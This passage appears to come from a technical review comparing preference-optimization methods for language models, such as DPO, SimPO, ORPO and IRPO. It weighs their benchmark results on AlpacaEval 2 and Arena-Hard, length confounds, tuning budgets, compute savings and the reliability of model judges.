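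There is a simpler description of what this training does. Since the reward is the starting model's own log-likelihood, the answer with the highest reward is the one that the starting model already found most likely. With a KL penalty of weight β towards the same starting model π₀, the optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β).

The experiment used β = 0.01. If α = 1, the exponent is 101, so an answer that was 10% more likely than another becomes about 15,000 times as likely. Actual training would stop well short of that, but it also concentrates probability on answers the model already favored. This could easily help in mathematics if the model's usual mistake is to stray from the problem. In the paper's example, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. The results don't include a comparison with sampling more conservatively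 from the original model, which might produce some of the same gain.

Concentrating on likely answers can't correct a mistake the model makes confidently. Li and colleagues warn that a model might reward itself for false or harmful statements that fit the patterns it has learned. They suggest periodically correcting the model with a small amount of human feedback or a rule-based check.

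## Benchmark results against methods that keep a reference

An implicit reward can rank existing answers well even if the trained model writes poor ones, so most users care more about benchmarks that score the model's own answers. On these benchmarks, SimPO usually scores higher than DPO and ORPO usually scores lower than DPO, but the gaps vary a lot between papers.

### The SimPO paper's results

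Meng and colleagues compared the methods in 2024 on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in the Base and Instruct setups, with prompts from UltraFeedback throughout. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one it generated.

| Method | Reference model | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
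|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | Yes | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | Yes | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| R-DPO | Yes | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| ORPO | No | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | No | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO scored 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO. The other reference-free methods (ORPO, CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF) scored below DPO in every setup, so dropping the reference model can't by itself explain SimPO's lead.

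The methods rank differently on Arena-Hard, which uses the same judge but doesn't adjust for length. SimPO beat DPO in every setup, by 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base but only 1.2 on Llama-3-Instruct. On Mistral-Instruct, all five reference-free methods beat DPO's 16.3, and CPO came first with 22.6. Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favors long answers, and CPO's were about 50% longer than SimPO's. Length is a weaker explanation for the other results, because ORPO and RRHF also beat DPO with answers almost the same length as DPO's.

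Some of these gaps are within the margin of error. The standard deviation of the raw AlpacaEval win rates is about 1.4 points for the better models. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals for SimPO and DPO overlap on Llama-3-Instruct (32.0 to 35.9 and 30.3 to 34.8) but are far apart on Mistral-Base. Neither the standard deviation nor the intervals include variation between training runs. On MT-Bench, SimPO and DPO differed by at most 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and Meng and colleagues say this benchmark separates the methods poorly.

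When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct data with a stronger reward model, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3 to 48.2 and SimPO's from 44.7 to 53.7. Relabelling therefore improved DPO's result more than switching to SimPO with the old labels did. With the new labels, both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5, so SimPO's length-controlled lead came entirely from its shorter answers. On Gemma 2 9B, SimPO led DPO by 72.4 to 67.8 on AlpacaEval 2, but they were nearly tied on Arena-Hard, at 59.1 and 58.9.

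### The ORPO paper's results

Hong and colleagues had reported much better results for ORPO two months earlier. They trained three small OPT models and used a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model to score ORPO's answers against the other method's. The table shows how often ORPO's answer scored higher.

| Model | Against DPO, Helpful and Harmless | Against DPO, UltraFeedback | Against supervised only, Helpful and Harmless | Against supervised only, UltraFeedback |
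|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% | 84.0% | 73.2% |
| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% | 82.7% | 80.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% | 78.0% | 69.4% |

Hong and colleagues emphasize that ORPO's win rate against DPO rises with model size, but its win rate against supervised fine-tuning is lowest for the largest model on both datasets. This suggests that the trend comes at least partly from DPO getting worse with size. DPO used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ at every size, and the same settings are unlikely to suit models that differ tenfold in size.

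The results on larger models have a similar problem. On Phi-2, ORPO scored far higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but DPO scored only 0.8%, compared with 0.1% for supervised fine-tuning, so its training had probably gone wrong. For Mistral 7B, Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with Zephyr-β, a published model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. ORPO scored 11.3% and Zephyr-β 11.0%, with standard errors of about 1 point. Training on a cleaned version of the dataset raised ORPO's score to 12.2%.

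Meng and colleagues report almost the same raw win rate for ORPO (12.2) and DPO (12.5) on Mistral-Base. Both papers therefore find the two methods about equal on Mistral 7B with UltraFeedback. Their results differ on the other models, where the papers also used the methods differently.

Meng and colleagues started ORPO from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, because this gave better results than starting from the pretrained one. In the Instruct setups, the preferred answers were also sampled from the starting model, so ORPO's supervised term could add little. On Llama-3-Instruct, ORPO gained only 2.5 points over the starting model, while DPO gained 14.3. This comparison doesn't test what Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to do, which is to turn a pretrained model into an assistant in one stage. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* found that ORPO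 matches DPO after a supervised stage if the supervised term is removed from ORPO's loss.

Meng and colleagues also tuned DPO better in the SimPO paper, searching three values of β and four learning rates. The learning rates were all at most a fifth of the one Hong and colleagues used, though small models often tolerate higher rates.

The judges also differed. Hong and colleagues trained their reward model on the same dataset as the models it scored, so it may have rewarded quirks of that dataset. They also sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which draws from the model's full distribution. This probably helped ORPO, because its answers to a given prompt vary less than DPO's and should include fewer unlikely, poor ones.

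### Savings in time and memory

A reference-free method may be worth using even if its answers are no better, because it takes less time and memory to train. In the Llama-3-Base setup on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU.

The time saving is close to the expected quarter. If a forward pass over one answer counts as one unit of computation, DPO needs eight units per pair and SimPO needs six. Hong and colleagues correctly point out that ORPO halves the number of forward passes, from four to two, but this overstates the saving because most of the computation is in the backward passes.

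Meng and colleagues acknowledge that computing the reference scores in advance would make DPO as memory-efficient as SimPO, though they say this isn't standard practice. Precomputing doesn't save time in a single pass through the data, because the reference model still has to process every answer once. Over three passes, DPO with precomputed scores would need 20 units per pair, only 11% more than SimPO's 18.

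ORPO can save more compute by skipping the supervised stage. With one pass per stage, supervised fine-tuning and DPO together take 3 + 8 = 11 units per pair, and ORPO takes 6. But the saving depends on how long ORPO trains. Hong and colleagues' appendix lists ten passes for ORPO, or 60 units, compared with one supervised pass and three DPO passes for the baseline, or 27 units. However, they kept the best checkpoint for most models and could have stopped earlier.

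### One recipe in three papers

Two later papers repeated the SimPO paper's relabelled setup, which trains Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. Zhao and colleagues sampled and labelled the answers themselves for their RainbowPO study, while Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, used the dataset that Meng and colleagues released. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

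| Paper | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 26.0 | 48.2 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, one pass | 22.9 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 22.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues, three passes | 22.9 | 43.7 | 48.4 | – |
| Jang and colleagues | 22.9 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 35.7 |

The order is the same every time, with SimPO first and ORPO last. This is good evidence that SimPO does better than DPO in this setup. But each method's scores vary, by 6 points for SimPO, 10 for DPO and 15 for ORPO, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. In Zhao and colleagues' run, ORPO didn't improve the model.

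Even the untrained starting model's score differs by 3 points between papers, so part of the variation must come from how the papers generated or scored the answers. The rest probably comes from training and tuning. Readers therefore can't compare a DPO score in one paper with a SimPO score in another.

### The number of training passes

The one-pass results exaggerate SimPO's lead. Zhao and colleagues found that two more passes and some further tuning raised DPO's score by almost 6 points and SimPO's by less than half a point. They also had Llama 3 70B judge the same answers.

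| Judge and score | DPO, one pass | SimPO, one pass | DPO, three passes | SimPO, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 38.0 | 48.0 | 43.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 37.4 | 41.2 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, length-controlled | 55.5 | 61.9 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, raw | 54.0 | 54.2 | 58.2 | 56.5 |

After three passes, SimPO had a clear lead only in the length-controlled score from GPT-4 Turbo. By then DPO's answers were 24% longer than SimPO's, so much of SimPO's advantage was again that its answers were shorter.

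In preliminary experiments, Meng and colleagues found that a single training pass generally worked best for all methods, and they used one pass throughout the comparison. If DPO learns more slowly than SimPO, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest, this choice favored SimPO.

RainbowPO, which keeps part of the reference model, follows the same pattern as DPO. After one pass, it scored 48.1 to SimPO's 48.0 under GPT-4 Turbo and slightly less than SimPO under Llama 3 70B. After three passes, it led 51.7 to 48.4 under GPT-4 Turbo and 63.9 to 60.9 under Llama 3 70B. This may be because a reference model lets training continue longer before further training does harm. But RainbowPO also has other changes, including an adjusted learning-rate warm-up, and Zhao and colleagues tuned its parts one after another on this benchmark.

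### Separating the reference from averaging

SimPO removes DPO's reference model, but it also averages log-probabilities over the response's tokens and adds a margin, so a direct comparison can't show which change helped. Length-normalized DPO is a better baseline because it also averages, and differs from SimPO only in using a reference model instead of a fixed margin.

| Model and judge | Length-normalized DPO | SimPO |
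|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, GPT-4 Turbo | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct, GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, three passes, GPT-4 Turbo | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, three passes, Llama 3 70B | 61.4 | 60.9 |

The first two rows come from Meng and colleagues and the others from Zhao and colleagues. SimPO is far ahead in one row and roughly level in two. The 10-point gap on Mistral-Instruct is hard to trust because length-normalized DPO did worse than ordinary DPO there.

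When scores are averaged, removing the reference model has done little harm to chat quality and may have improved it. But Liu and colleagues' bare loss, which uses summed scores, did worse than DPO.

### IRPO's learned margin

IRPO removes the frozen model but still gives each pair its own margin. Jang and colleagues treat the preferred answers as samples from an unknown model π_w and the rejected answers as samples from another, π_l. They then maximize

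E[ r(x,y) − β log π_l(y|x) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_w ).

This rewards the trained model for staying close to the source of the preferred answers and for avoiding what the source of the rejected ones tends to write. The same steps as in DPO's derivation give the solution

π*(y|x) ∝ ( π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x) ) · exp( r(x,y)/β ),

so the ratio π_w/π_l takes the place of DPO's reference model. Nobody knows π_w or π_l, but the loss needs only their ratio. Jang and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator D, a model trained to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. If D(x,y) is the probability that y is a preferred answer, then a perfect discriminator satisfies

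log( D(x,y)/(1 − D(x,y)) ) = log( π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x) ).

Writing ℓ(x,y) for these log odds, the loss is

L_IRPO = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) − β[ ℓ(x,y_w) − ℓ(x,y_l) ] ).

This is the bare loss with a margin that is larger for pairs the discriminator separates more clearly. If D is 0.9 for the preferred answer and 0.1 for the rejected one, their log odds are 2.2 and −2.2, which gives a margin of 0.44 at β = 0.1.

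The discriminator is very similar to a reward model. Suppose both answers in every pair come from the same source, as in the Instruct setups, and the judge prefers y to another random answer from that source with probability p. Then π_w/π_l equals p/(1 − p). The judge's preferences therefore enter the solution twice, through the reward and through the ratio.

IRPO replaces the reference model with another model that has to be trained. Jang and colleagues used a discriminator with one billion parameters for Llama 3 8B, and one as large as Mistral 7B itself for Mistral 7B.

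A second version divides each answer's log-likelihood and log odds by the answer's length. With 200-token answers, β = 2 and the same discriminator outputs, the margin shrinks to 0.04, far below the 0.5 to 1.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO. At such settings, length-normalized IRPO is nearly SimPO without a margin.

Jang and colleagues compared both versions with earlier methods in four of the SimPO paper's setups. They report Arena-Hard scores with style control, which adjusts for formatting as well as length.

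| Setup | Benchmark | DPO | ORPO | SimPO | IRPO | IRPO, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 15.1 | 21.8 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Mistral-Base | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 11.5 | 11.3 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 25.4 | 24.2 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 28.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 23.1 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 18.9 | 22.1 |
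| Llama-3-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 39.0 | 27.0 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 31.7 | 26.2 | 32.7 | 29.1 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 46.6 | 35.7 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 30.9 | 27.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 is the difference between IRPO's and DPO's raw win rates on Mistral-Instruct. With length control, the difference shrinks to 2.7 points, and IRPO without normalization does worse than DPO on Mistral-Base. SimPO beats both versions of IRPO on AlpacaEval 2 in three of the four setups.

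The style-controlled scores are more informative about SimPO. Its lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was between 4 and 7 points in all four setups. On Arena-Hard with style control, it led by 7 points on Mistral-Base, but by only 1.7, 1.0 and 0.3 points in the other three. R-DPO, which uses a reference model, beat SimPO by 34.0 to 32.7 on Llama-3-Instruct. The two benchmarks use different questions, so style can't explain the whole change. Still, SimPO's advantage on technical questions is very small when training starts from an instruction-tuned model.

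### Tuning budgets

SimPO has two parameters to tune besides the learning rate, and DPO has one. The ranges that Meng and colleagues list give 48 combinations for SimPO, 16 for ORPO and 12 for DPO. They also went beyond SimPO's listed range for the relabelled Llama data.

A larger search gives a method more chances to get a lucky score. If all settings were equally good and scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best of 12 would be about 2.3 points above average and the best of 48 about 3.1, which would explain less than one point of SimPO's lead. The greater risk is that DPO's best setting lay outside the range searched. Liu and colleagues, for instance, found that a β of 0.01 worked best, which was the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried. The procedure favored DPO in one respect, because Meng and colleagues chose the sampling temperature for Llama-3-Base by testing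 DPO and then used it for every method.

Jang and colleagues found SimPO's results highly sensitive to γ, so it needs careful tuning. Afanasyev and Iov ran it with a single untuned setting, so their comparison of SLIME with SimPO is little evidence of how well SimPO can perform. They also trained with LoRA, which freezes most of the original weights and learns small additions to them. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but they used a rate that Meng and colleagues had used for full fine-tuning.

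Software is much less of an obstacle than tuning. Zhao and colleagues ran their comparison in TRL, an open-source training library that already included most of the methods they studied. Afanasyev and Iov used TRL in 2026 for both DPO and SimPO.

### Model judges and human votes

Nearly all of these scores come from language models used as judges. Zhao and colleagues cite agreement with human evaluators of 68.5% for AlpacaEval's GPT-4 Turbo judge and 67.5% for Llama 3 70B. After three passes, SimPO is clearly better when judged by GPT-4 Turbo but about equal when judged by Llama. Since the two judges agree with humans at similar rates, there is little reason to trust GPT-4 Turbo's result over Llama's.

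The judge may also favour the same kinds of answers as the model that labelled the training data. In the Base setups, GPT-4 scored the training answers and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results, so a method that fits GPT-4's scoring more closely would score higher even if people noticed no improvement. This can't fully explain SimPO's lead, because SimPO also beat DPO in the Instruct setups, where separate reward models labelled the data.

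Meng and colleagues submitted one of their SimPO models, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, to Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In September 2024 it ranked 25th overall, compared with 36th for the original Gemma model, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The votes show that users saw an improvement over the original model, but not whether they prefer SimPO to DPO, because Meng and colleagues didn't submit the DPO version.
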